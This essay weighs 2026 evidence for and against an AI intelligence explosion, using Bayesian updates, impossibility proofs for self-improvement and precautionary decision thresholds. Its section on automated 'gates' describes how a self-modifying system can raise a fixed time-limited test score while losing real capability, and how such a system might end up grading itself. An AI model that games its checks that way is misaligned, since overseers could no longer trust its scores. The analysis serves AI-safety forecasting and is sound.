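1. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.
2. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that.
3. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024. It roughly doubled in speed in late 2025.
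4. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor.
5. So Anthropic's doubling may be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later.

Epoch AI found something similar for the industry as a whole. Three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. This suggests the new kind of training caused the first acceleration. It is weaker evidence about the second acceleration, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before the company's own progress sped up, so nostalgebraist has to assume the method took time to have its full effect there.

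Other estimates of the speed-up look larger or smaller partly because they measure different things. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates the speed-up in engineering alone, although its author has since changed some of the views in it.

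| Source | What sped up | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Notes* | Code each contributor merges per day at Anthropic | 8 times |
| METR's *Notes* | Individual researchers at Anthropic | More than 2 times |
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026 |
| METR's assessment | Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks, from all causes | About 2 times |

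A forecaster who read only the first row would greatly overestimate how much research has sped up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes the same point about the company's own staff, who are writing more code and running more experiments. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many other potential bottlenecks, and says people still choose the priorities and judge the results.

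### Google DeepMind's two statements

In an October report covered by Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own work and found no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

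A month later the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

AI can be a major factor in AI research even if progress has not sped up. Suppose new ideas are getting harder to find, so that without AI's help progress would have slowed to 80 percent of last year's pace. If AI makes researchers 25 percent more productive, the pace is 0.8 × 1.25 times last year's, which is exactly the same as last year's. AI is then responsible for a fifth of the year's progress, which could count as a major factor.

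Kavukcuoglu's interview and the October report are harder to reconcile if he had Gemini 4 Argon in mind, because the report explained that model's high score without mentioning help from AI. In that case, the report deserves more weight, since it includes measurements. The interview has a Bayes factor close to 1, because the head of an AI company might well praise AI's contribution whether or not an intelligence explosion was beginning.

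The October report should make a forecaster think an intelligence explosion is somewhat less likely, but one could begin at a single company before its competitors noticed anything similar. The report would be stronger evidence if DeepMind's models had been as useful for research as Anthropic's, but outsiders can't easily judge whether they were.

### What researchers expected in 2025

A forecaster might also take researchers' opinions as evidence. In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including 11 current or former researchers at leading AI companies and nine academics. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and the risks.

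Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about what would follow, as the earlier split between company and university researchers suggests.

This agreement is only weak evidence for an explosion. Field and colleagues recruited 15 of the 25 interviewees through papers and workshops on subjects such as self-improvement, and people who study a possibility tend to take it seriously whether or not it will happen. The interviews also took place before the accelerations of 2026. The path most interviewees described has held up well so far, but it could end in steady progress as easily as in an explosion.

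Their expectations about secrecy may be more useful. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies that build models capable of AI research to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If the first group is right, an intelligence explosion could be under way for some time before outsiders see it, so a lack of public evidence would be weaker evidence against one.

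### Assistance, better improvement and compounding gains

The phrase "AI is improving AI" can describe three quite different situations, and a roadmap for the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, helps to separate them. It distinguishes an AI agent from the *improver*, the mechanism that proposes changes to the agent, tests them and decides which to keep. Each round works like this:

new agent = what the improver makes of the old agent and the feedback on its work

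An agent can get better over many rounds while the method that improves it stays the same. For example, a student working through a French textbook improves every week using the same book. If she learns enough to write herself a better textbook, her method of learning has improved too. Her gains compound only if each textbook helps her write an even better one.

**AI already assists research.** It writes code and runs experiments at all the leading companies, and OpenAI reports that its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

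**AI improves the ability to improve.** If METR is right about Anthropic, the company's staff and models together now improve models faster than they used to, mostly because of the models. People are still part of the process, so this falls short of the "strong" self-improvement that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang looked for and did not find.

A direct test would vary only the AI researcher. A company could give last year's AI researcher and this year's the same starting model, computing power and three months to work, then compare how much each improved the model. A better result from this year's would show that the AI had become better at improving models, regardless of what the company's human researchers were doing.

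**Nobody has observed the gains compounding over generations of AI.** Compounding would mean that each new generation speeds up research further, so that the pace goes from 1 to 2, then to 4, then to 8. After a single doubling, this looks the same as a pace that rises to 2 and stays there. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's progress followed roughly a straight line both before and after its one acceleration, although the data are sparse and noisy. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year applies only if the acceleration compounds.

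An intelligence explosion would probably begin with a speed-up like Anthropic's, but a one-time improvement in tools would also produce one. This limits how much the evidence from 2026 should change anyone's forecast.

### One update, worked through

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 percent credence that an intelligence explosion is beginning, or odds of 1 to 9. The table gives illustrative probabilities for four observations. The fourth column is for each observation alone, and the last column also takes into account the observations in the rows above.

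| Observation | If an explosion is beginning | If progress is steady | Bayes factor alone | Bayes factor given the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace doubled | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster | 40% | 20% | 2 | 1.14 |
| The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts | 80% | 40% | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind found no speed-up | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
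| All four | – | – | 6 | 1.7 |

If she multiplies the factors in the fourth column, she gets 3 × 2 × 2 × 0.5, or 6. Her odds become 6 to 9, and her credence rises from 10 to 40 percent. That increase is too large, because the first three observations are related.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast mainly because of an estimate of the speed-up at one company. The forecaster has already counted such an estimate in the first row, so she should give the revision a factor of about 1.

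Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's falling loss are related in another way, because both might have the same ordinary cause. Suppose that progress is steady, but that there is a 25 percent chance that some new training method has spread from one company to the other. If it has, each acceleration had a 50 percent chance of happening, and if it has not, each had a 10 percent chance. The calculation then goes as follows:

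1. The chance of either acceleration on its own is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 20 percent, as in the table.
2. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent.
3. With the possible shared cause, it is 0.25 × 0.5² + 0.75 × 0.1², or 7 percent.
4. If an explosion is beginning, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percent.
5. The Bayes factor for the pair is therefore 24 divided by 7, or about 3.4, and not 6.

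Once she knows about Anthropic, the news from OpenAI multiplies her odds by only 1.14. (Step 4 assumes that the two accelerations are independent if an explosion is beginning. If an explosion would tend to produce both together, the factor for the pair would be somewhat higher.) With DeepMind's report included, the combined factor is about 1.7, which raises her credence from 10 to 16 percent.

Most of the difference between 16 and 40 percent comes from counting overlapping evidence twice. Someone who followed the news closely in November could make a much larger error, because dozens of articles and posts discussed the same two METR publications. Treating each article or post as new evidence would soon bring almost anyone close to certainty.

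Someone could reasonably choose other numbers. A forecaster who thinks nostalgebraist is probably right might put the probability of Anthropic's doubling under steady progress at 40 percent, which cuts the doubling's factor from 3 to 1.5. A forecaster who has seen the redacted evidence might justify a factor of 10. Either way, the disagreement is about a particular probability, which is easier to argue about than whether AI is really improving itself.

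### Evidence that would move both sides further

A repeated speed-up would favour an explosion much more strongly than any evidence so far. Suppose one company's pace doubles again within a year, and then again in less time, while its computing power and staff stay about the same. This might have a 50 percent chance if an explosion is beginning and a 2 percent chance if progress is steady. That 25-to-1 ratio would raise a credence of 10 percent in an explosion to about 74 percent.

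The condition about computing power matters because growing computing power can make software improvements look larger than they are. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much computing power as it used in 2025. Matching that model with the 2025 methods would have taken ten times the 2025 computing power, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But some methods help more in larger training runs. When the company tries the new methods with only the 2025 computing power, they are 2.5 times as efficient. The second figure is the relevant one for an explosion in software alone. Davidson guesses that the difference is small in practice and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

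Loss curves from more companies would help too. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If several companies' losses began to fall faster in the same few months, OpenAI's backlog of research would no longer explain the acceleration, though a new method that spread among the companies still might.

The strongest evidence for steady progress would be a company where AI did nearly all the research for two years and progress was no faster than before. This might have a 2 percent chance if an explosion were beginning and a 50 percent chance if progress is steady, so seeing it would lower a 10 percent credence in an explosion to less than half a percent. The company would have to show that it had not slowed down on purpose, since a deliberate pause would produce the same result. A sceptic could also point to a test in which this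 year's AI, given the same model to improve and the same computing power as last year's AI, improved it no further. One such failure might be bad luck, but repeated failures over several generations would be hard to explain if the gains were compounding.

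## What it would take to prove fast self-improvement impossible

Evidence from AI companies can make an intelligence explosion look more or less probable, but a proof that one cannot happen would end the dispute regardless of that evidence. Nobody has an accepted proof that an explosion is impossible, or that one is possible, and people on both sides draw the wrong conclusion from the lack of proof.

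The lack of a proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible is a reason to give it a probability above zero, but not a high one. Some enthusiasts reason that an explosion is likely because nobody can prove it impossible. By the same reasoning, a particular lottery ticket would be likely to win, because nobody can prove that it will lose, yet its chance of winning is only one in millions.

The lack of proof that an explosion is possible doesn't justify ignoring it, though some sceptics think it does. A woman whose cat is missing should ask her neighbour to look in his shed, even if she can't prove that the cat could have squeezed in.

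The philosopher William Lycan, writing about free will, proposed that anyone who calls something impossible must give an argument, unless the impossibility is obvious, as with a married bachelor. Good's story of machines that design better machines contains no obvious contradiction, so under Lycan's rule anyone who says it cannot come true must explain why.

Rewording a claim can defeat the rule that puts the burden of proof on positive claims. It doesn't affect Lycan's rule, which puts the burden on claims of impossibility, because such a claim covers every case however it is worded. The claim that AI cannot improve itself quickly, for example, covers every program that anyone could ever write. If the sceptic has no argument for it, Lycan's rule lets the believer treat an intelligence explosion as possible, but not as probable.

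Showing that something is improbable is usually easier than proving it impossible. A locksmith who says a lock is hard to pick can point to a hundred people who tried and failed. If he says nobody can pick it, he has to rule out every tool and technique, including ones nobody has invented. Likewise, a sceptic who thinks an intelligence explosion improbable can cite diminishing returns and bottlenecks without having to show that they would stop every possible system.

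### What a proof has to do

For over two thousand years, geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. His proof illustrates what an impossibility proof needs if it is to settle a practical dispute:

1. **The theorem must be valid.** Mathematicians have had almost two centuries to find a mistake in Wantzel's and have not found one.
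2. **Its assumptions must be true of real systems.** Wantzel assumed an unmarked straightedge. Anyone who makes two marks on it can divide any angle into three, by a method known since Archimedes.
3. **Its conclusion must rule out the claim in dispute, and not only a perfect version of it.** Wantzel ruled out an exact method. A carpenter with a protractor can still get close enough to build a shelf.

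A proof that may fail can still lower a reader's estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion is. Suppose she puts the chance at 20 percent, then reads a proposed proof that an explosion is impossible. If she thinks the proof has a 30 percent chance of working, and would stay at 20 percent if it did not, her new estimate is 0.7 × 20, or 14 percent. To get close to zero, she would have to be almost certain that the proof is valid, that it applies to real AI and that it rules out what she was worried about.

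### Learning to behave like a human

Several arguments against human-level or self-improving AI come from complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a host wants to invite at least 40 of her 100 acquaintances, and no two guests may be enemies. She can check a proposed list of 40 quickly, since it contains only 780 pairs, but finding a suitable list may take very long because there are about 10³⁰ possible lists, and each additional acquaintance doubles that number.

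A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if such a method can solve it, and *P* is the class of these problems. *NP* is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time method can check a proposed solution. The host's problem is in NP. It is also *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved it.

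NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases, and other cases can be easy. If the host's acquaintances belong to two feuding families, and nobody has enemies in their own family, she can invite the larger family.

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) uses this theory to try to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on human behaviour. It concludes that any system companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" at best.

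They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who has every advantage. Ingenia gets flawless examples of how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The standard for success is also very low. If two of eight possible responses are human-like in each situation, a program that picks at random succeeds 25 percent of the time. Ingenia only needs a program that does slightly better than that, and the method may fail to find one on most attempts. (The margin over chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but only polynomially.)

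The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string of zeros and ones with a yes or a no. She knows that either some small, fast program predicts every answer, or no small program does appreciably better than a coin toss, and she has to find out which. Work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this puzzle is intractable. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

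1. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give that method the examples from any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle in place of examples of human behaviour.
3. Run it many times, test the resulting programs on new examples and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it does not, there is almost certainly no perfect program.
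5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So Ingenia has no such method.

If the proof worked, it would apply to every future learning method. Real engineers also have much messier data than Ingenia, so their task looks harder.

The argument depends on step 2. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method for learning human behaviour need not work on the puzzle's examples. Those examples can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of a good encryption program, which nobody could learn to predict from examples. Human behaviour is highly structured (people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance), and children can learn parts of it, such as speaking French.

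If Ingenia's method has to work on arbitrary data, the proof can be valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If the method only has to work on human behaviour, step 2 of the proof is a mistake.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out things computers already do. Replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, doesn't change the mathematics of the proof, yet a neural network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

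A defender might try to repair the proof by showing that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as encryption, since people can encrypt messages by hand. Guerzhoy answers that predicting what someone will write with a secret codebook is not a natural or interesting problem. Other people cannot do it either, and nobody considers them less intelligent for that. A repair would also need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Finally, every learning method has built-in assumptions, and the repair would have to address the possibility that these might suit human behaviour.

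The journal that published the proof accepted Guerzhoy's objection for publication in 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. They were mainly arguing against the claim that AGI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that claim.

Even a repaired proof might not rule out fast self-improvement. It would concern programs that learn to imitate people, and an AI could be an excellent AI researcher without behaving much like a person. Such an AI could learn which training methods work by trying them and measuring the results.

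### P versus NP

Drew McDermott, who objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit, also argued from P versus NP. Such an argument can start from the fact that many planning and design problems are NP-hard. If P and NP are different, greater intelligence does not make these problems easy. For example, a computer that tries every possible guest list can handle only ten more acquaintances if it becomes a thousand times faster. A machine that had redesigned itself many times would still face the problems its designers could not solve.

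NP-hardness would be a serious obstacle if a machine had to solve the worst cases of these problems exactly in order to improve itself. But approximate solutions can be good enough. Delivery companies face an NP-hard problem when they plan their vans' routes, and they get the parcels delivered by using routes that are nearly the shortest. Human AI researchers have worked under the same limits since 1956 and have still made large improvements.

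*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) offers another answer to people who believe that humans are purely physical and that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language. A physical process on Earth did produce it, so either P equals NP after all or something exponentially improbable happened here. A sceptic could accept the improbable event on the grounds that nobody would be around to discuss it if it had not happened, but that is a lot to assume in order to defend the argument.

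Evolution took billions of years, though, so its success is no evidence that improvement can be fast. A sceptic can also argue that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns on hard problems. That is plausible, but researchers have to test it by measuring those returns.

### A perfect test for improvements

An AI company that lets a system modify itself needs a way to decide which changes to keep. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call an automatic test for this a *gate*. They prove that no gate can always reach a decision, accept every improvement and reject every other change.

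The proof works like a boy who does the opposite of whatever his sister predicts out loud. However well she knows him, she cannot be right. It has five steps:

1. Give a program a score of 1 if it prints "1" when someone runs it, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0.
2. Suppose a perfect gate exists. Write a new program that runs the gate on the new program's own code. (A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can refer to themselves in this way.)
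3. If the gate accepts the new program, the program prints "0". It is no improvement, so the gate should have rejected it.
4. If the gate rejects the new program, the program prints "1". It is an improvement, so the gate should have accepted it.
5. The gate is wrong either way, so no perfect gate exists.

The theorem is valid, and its proof has a machine-checkable version. The result also covers gates that keep their code secret and gates that use randomness but must be right at least two thirds of the time. It does not cover gates that consult a person.

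But the theorem rules out only a perfect gate. Clinical trials find good drugs even though no regulator could approve every drug that works and never approve one that doesn't. Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not imply that self-improvement is impossible. If a company limits the time for each test and considers a fixed number of proposed changes, a gate can reliably find one that raises the test score, if any of them does.

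A gate could also accept only changes that came with a proof that they were improvements. It would never accept a bad change, but it would reject infinitely many good ones. This is a smaller handicap than it seems, because the gate could still accept infinitely many other good ones.

Moser and colleagues also show how a gate with a time limit can go wrong, which should worry enthusiasts more. Suppose a program can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. An update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. Its score rises to 1, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time falls to nine. After five such updates, it scores 5 but can solve only five of the tasks. A rising score on a fixed test is therefore not enough to show that a system is improving, though the company would notice this loss if it sometimes repeated the test with a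 longer time limit.

In *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), Majumdar makes a related argument that no procedure can correctly certify in every case whether a system is AGI, and that a plan for self-improvement therefore makes no sense if it needs an AI to certify its own general intelligence. But self-improvement does not need such a certificate. For example, a company can check whether its new model can train a successor more cheaply by comparing training costs.

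### Models trained on their own output

A company that lets its models generate their own training data could in principle create an endless series of models without any new human writing. A paper from January 2026, since revised as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), argues that this kind of loop does not lead to an intelligence explosion.

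In the simplest version, each model learns only to imitate the one before it. Its average loss on the old model's output is

loss = entropy of the old model + divergence between the two models

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, and training the new model doesn't change it. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and positive if they differ. The loss is therefore lowest when the new model is an exact copy of the old one, and so no better than it.

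With a limited amount of data, the models get worse. Suppose a word makes up 1 percent of the old model's output, and the new model learns the frequency of each word from a random sample of 100 words. The word has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the sample, in which case no later model in the series will use it. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two words picked at random are different. Sampling N words per round reduces this chance by an average fraction of 1/N each time, so with 100 words, half of the diversity is gone after about 69 rounds.

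All this assumes that nothing outside the loop corrects the models. Even a small, shrinking share of outside data can be enough to correct them. Suppose outside data make up one half of the training mixture in the first round, one third in the second, one quarter in the third and so on. After 99 rounds, the outside share has fallen to 1 percent and, ignoring sampling noise, only 1 percent of the original error remains. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the original error remains no matter how many rounds follow.

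The correction can also come from sources other than human writing. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who wins. A proof checker can reject a bad proof, and a clock can show whether new code runs faster. Zenil and colleagues accept all these cases and call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". AI companies already train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the mathematics of pure imitation does not describe what they do.

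Sceptics can still reasonably argue that, while winning at chess is a fixed goal, a system that kept improving in every field would eventually have to improve its own tests too. It might then mistake agreement with itself for being right. So it is important for a company to keep some test that the system cannot change, such as an experiment in the physical world.

### Minds and mathematical models

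The boldest claim comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, who hold that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their October paper defends a book they first published in 2022. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the whole human organism in its surroundings.
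3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

They support step 3 with the idea of *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In a non-ergodic example they borrow, a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all players grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90, and over many rounds almost everyone's money shrinks towards nothing. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is also non-ergodic, so past data cannot adequately prepare a machine for new situations.

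A machine trained on the past has no guarantee of success in a changed world, but that does not mean it will fail. Weather forecasters also work with partial models of a complex system, and their forecasts for tomorrow are useful.

A common reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer could in principle simulate any physical system. They answer that nobody could ever obtain the necessary equations or measure the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. This is a good answer, and it does not assume anything non-physical about the mind. But it leaves them with the more modest claim that people cannot get the right model, even if a computer could run it.

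The argument then depends on the assumption that people need an adequate model of the mind before they can build something equally intelligent. Evolution produced human intelligence without any model, and breeders produced fast horses long before anyone understood how muscles work. Engineers who train a neural network choose a goal and a way of adjusting the network, without working out how the finished system will do its job. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is itself a model, and only a partial one. That may be true, but they do not prove any limit on what a partial model can do.

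Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of words or symbols that weren't in their training material. A month before their paper appeared, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and no training material could have contained that solution. They could answer that mathematics is a "logic system", their term for a system whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. But a lot of AI research consists of mathematics and code, so AI might then be able to do much of that research too.

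Much of the paper concerns flawed tests of AI. In one popular programming test, for example, OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59 percent of them. Landgrebe and Smith concede that such flaws show only that the test cannot establish that the models have the ability, not that they lack it.

### Theorems and widely held beliefs

Nobody will ever build the perfect gate that Moser and colleagues ruled out, just as nobody will find the method that Wantzel ruled out. The arguments from complexity theory are less secure because they assume that P and NP are different, or something similar. Such limits are widely believed but unproven, and experts have recently been wrong about two other limits.

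One of these concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The other concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n towns, which takes about n³ steps with the standard method. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster than they are now.

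Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in October 2026, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their methods lower the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened.

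The refutation shows that experts can study a supposed limit for years without discovering that it is false. Any result that depended on 3SUM taking n² steps now needs another basis. Anyone who argues that self-improvement is impossible because of a widely accepted limit should therefore check whether anyone has proved the limit, and allow for error if nobody has.

But the improvement is small. If the two methods were otherwise equally efficient, the new exponent would save about 1 percent of the steps for a list of a million numbers. Saving half the steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The result is not evidence that limits on computing are about to collapse. It also does little to suggest that P equals NP, which would mean replacing methods that take 2ⁿ steps with methods that take a fixed power of n.

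The exponents could still fall further. People once assumed that multiplying two n × n tables of numbers required n³ steps, but the exponent fell to 2.81 in 1969 and was below 2.4 by 1990. A sceptic's argument that requires 3SUM to take n² steps has already failed. But the argument may not depend on an exact exponent, and the new result hardly affects it if it assumes only that searching very long lists will continue to take a lot of computation.

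## How the cost of being wrong changes the burden

People often act without proof. A homeowner near a river can spend $100 on a barrier that would keep out half of all floods. A flood would do $20,000 of damage. The barrier is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 1 percent, so it can make sense to buy it even if she thinks a flood is very unlikely.

The same reasoning applies to any loss of size L that has a probability p, and any precaution that costs C and removes a fraction e of the chance of the loss:

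1. Without the precaution, the average loss is p × L.
2. The precaution reduces the average loss by p × e × L.
3. The precaution pays if that reduction is greater than C, which means that p must be greater than C/(eL).

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the chance of it. The threshold is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1 percent. It rises if the precaution costs more or does less:

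| Cost (C) | Fraction of the chance removed (e) | Threshold when L is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 200% |

The last precaution would be a waste even if the catastrophe were certain.

The probability in this rule is the probability of the loss, which is lower than that of an intelligence explosion if an explosion might do no harm. Someone who gives an explosion a 10 percent chance, and thinks one in five explosions would end in catastrophe, should compare 2 percent, plus the chance of a catastrophe without an explosion, with the threshold. Besides a forecast, the advocate of a precaution has to give some reason to think that it would work, and an error of a factor of ten in e matters as much as one in p.

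### When caution is also dangerous

The *precautionary principle* is a popular rule for decisions like these. As Pigliucci and Boudry describe it, when people suspect that a new policy or action is harmful, the burden of proof falls on those who believe it is harmless. Under a weaker version, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. This version fits the threshold rule, but the stronger one can conflict with it because it favours the status quo however small the suspected risk is.

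The stronger version's main weakness is that doing nothing can also cause harm. A regulator who delays a new drug may save patients from its side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it. If people suspect harm from both choices, the principle forbids both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raises both concerns about AI. He calls building it too fast "reckless", but also recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

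The threshold rule can account for this if the cost of a precaution includes the harm it might do. Suppose a slowdown costs 1 unit directly and has a 4 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, perhaps because a hostile country gets ahead. Its total expected cost is 5 units, so the threshold in the first row of the table rises from 1 to 5 percent.

People who accept this reasoning can still disagree about how much harm caution does. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. She expects that if people stopped AI development and it turned out to be safe and valuable, they would remember to start again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues instead that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate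 risk to humanity's existence. On this account, AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter.

Their dispute is largely about how long a pause would last. People would lose a year of AI's benefits in a one-year pause and all of them in a permanent one. wolajacy's argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one, since wolajacy expects hardware to keep improving through the winter. But many people alive today would die before a delay of several decades ended.

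### Tiny chances of vast losses

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows, which causes trouble when the loss is enormous. In Pascal's wager, the loss is eternal damnation, so even a small chance that God exists seems to justify believing in him. Pigliucci and Boudry object that a perfect being might not punish unbelievers, and might even congratulate sceptics on their critical thinking. If some possible gods reward doubt and others punish it, both belief and doubt risk vast losses, and the calculation depends on tiny differences between probabilities that nobody can estimate.

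*Pascal's mugging* is a more recent, secular version of Pascal's wager. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and Nick Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, so the mugger raises the reward until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, so something must be wrong with the plain calculation or with the numbers Pascal puts into it.

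Several people have proposed ignoring very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero. He chose this figure because it was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within the next day, a risk such men ignore. But a cutoff gives odd results if someone applies it separately to each of many small risks. The chance of dying on any one car journey is far below one in 10,000, yet it is sensible to wear a seat belt on every journey.

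A second limit caps how good or bad an outcome can count as being, so that the mugger cannot keep raising his offer. But once losses are near the cap, a loss a thousand times larger counts as hardly any worse. Robin Hanson proposed instead that the probability should fall as the promise grows, because very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others. A stranger's claim that Pascal is one of them should therefore start with a tiny prior. Holden Karnofsky, writing about charity in 2011, recommended treating a rough estimate of a huge benefit as weak evidence and moving it most of the way back towards what good charities normally achieve.

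None of these limits is a reason to ignore a probability of a few percent. Households reasonably insure against fires that fewer than one in a hundred of them will have in a given year. But the problem can still arise when e is very small. Even if an AI catastrophe has a 5 percent chance, one small donor may have less than one chance in a billion of preventing it. A donor who gives because trillions of future lives would outweigh those odds is reasoning much as the mugger wants Pascal to. A government that could remove a tenth of the risk doesn't have to rely on such tiny odds to justify acting.

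### What weak evidence means for giving and policy

Thorstad, who argues against the singularity hypothesis, says it helped to move charitable money away from global health and towards preventing catastrophes from self-improving AI. In his view, if people should have little confidence in the hypothesis, some of the reasons for that move are weaker.

Suppose, as an invented example, that $1 million could either save 200 lives from malaria or fund safety research that removes a millionth of the chance of a catastrophe killing 8 billion people. The research saves more lives on average if the catastrophe's probability is above 200/8,000, or 2.5 percent. A donor who gives an intelligence explosion a 20 percent chance, and thinks a quarter of explosions would be catastrophic, puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and funds the research. If Thorstad persuades her to lower the chance of an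 explosion to 2 percent, her chance of catastrophe falls to 0.5 percent, and she should fund malaria prevention instead.

So Thorstad is right that the probability matters, even for a donor who cares only about expected results. But the threshold also depends on how much of the chance the research removes, which few people can estimate to within a factor of ten. If the research removed one part in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the threshold would be 0.25 percent, and she should fund it after all.

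Thorstad recognises that AI could be catastrophic without an intelligence explosion, but says that arguments for this face three hurdles:

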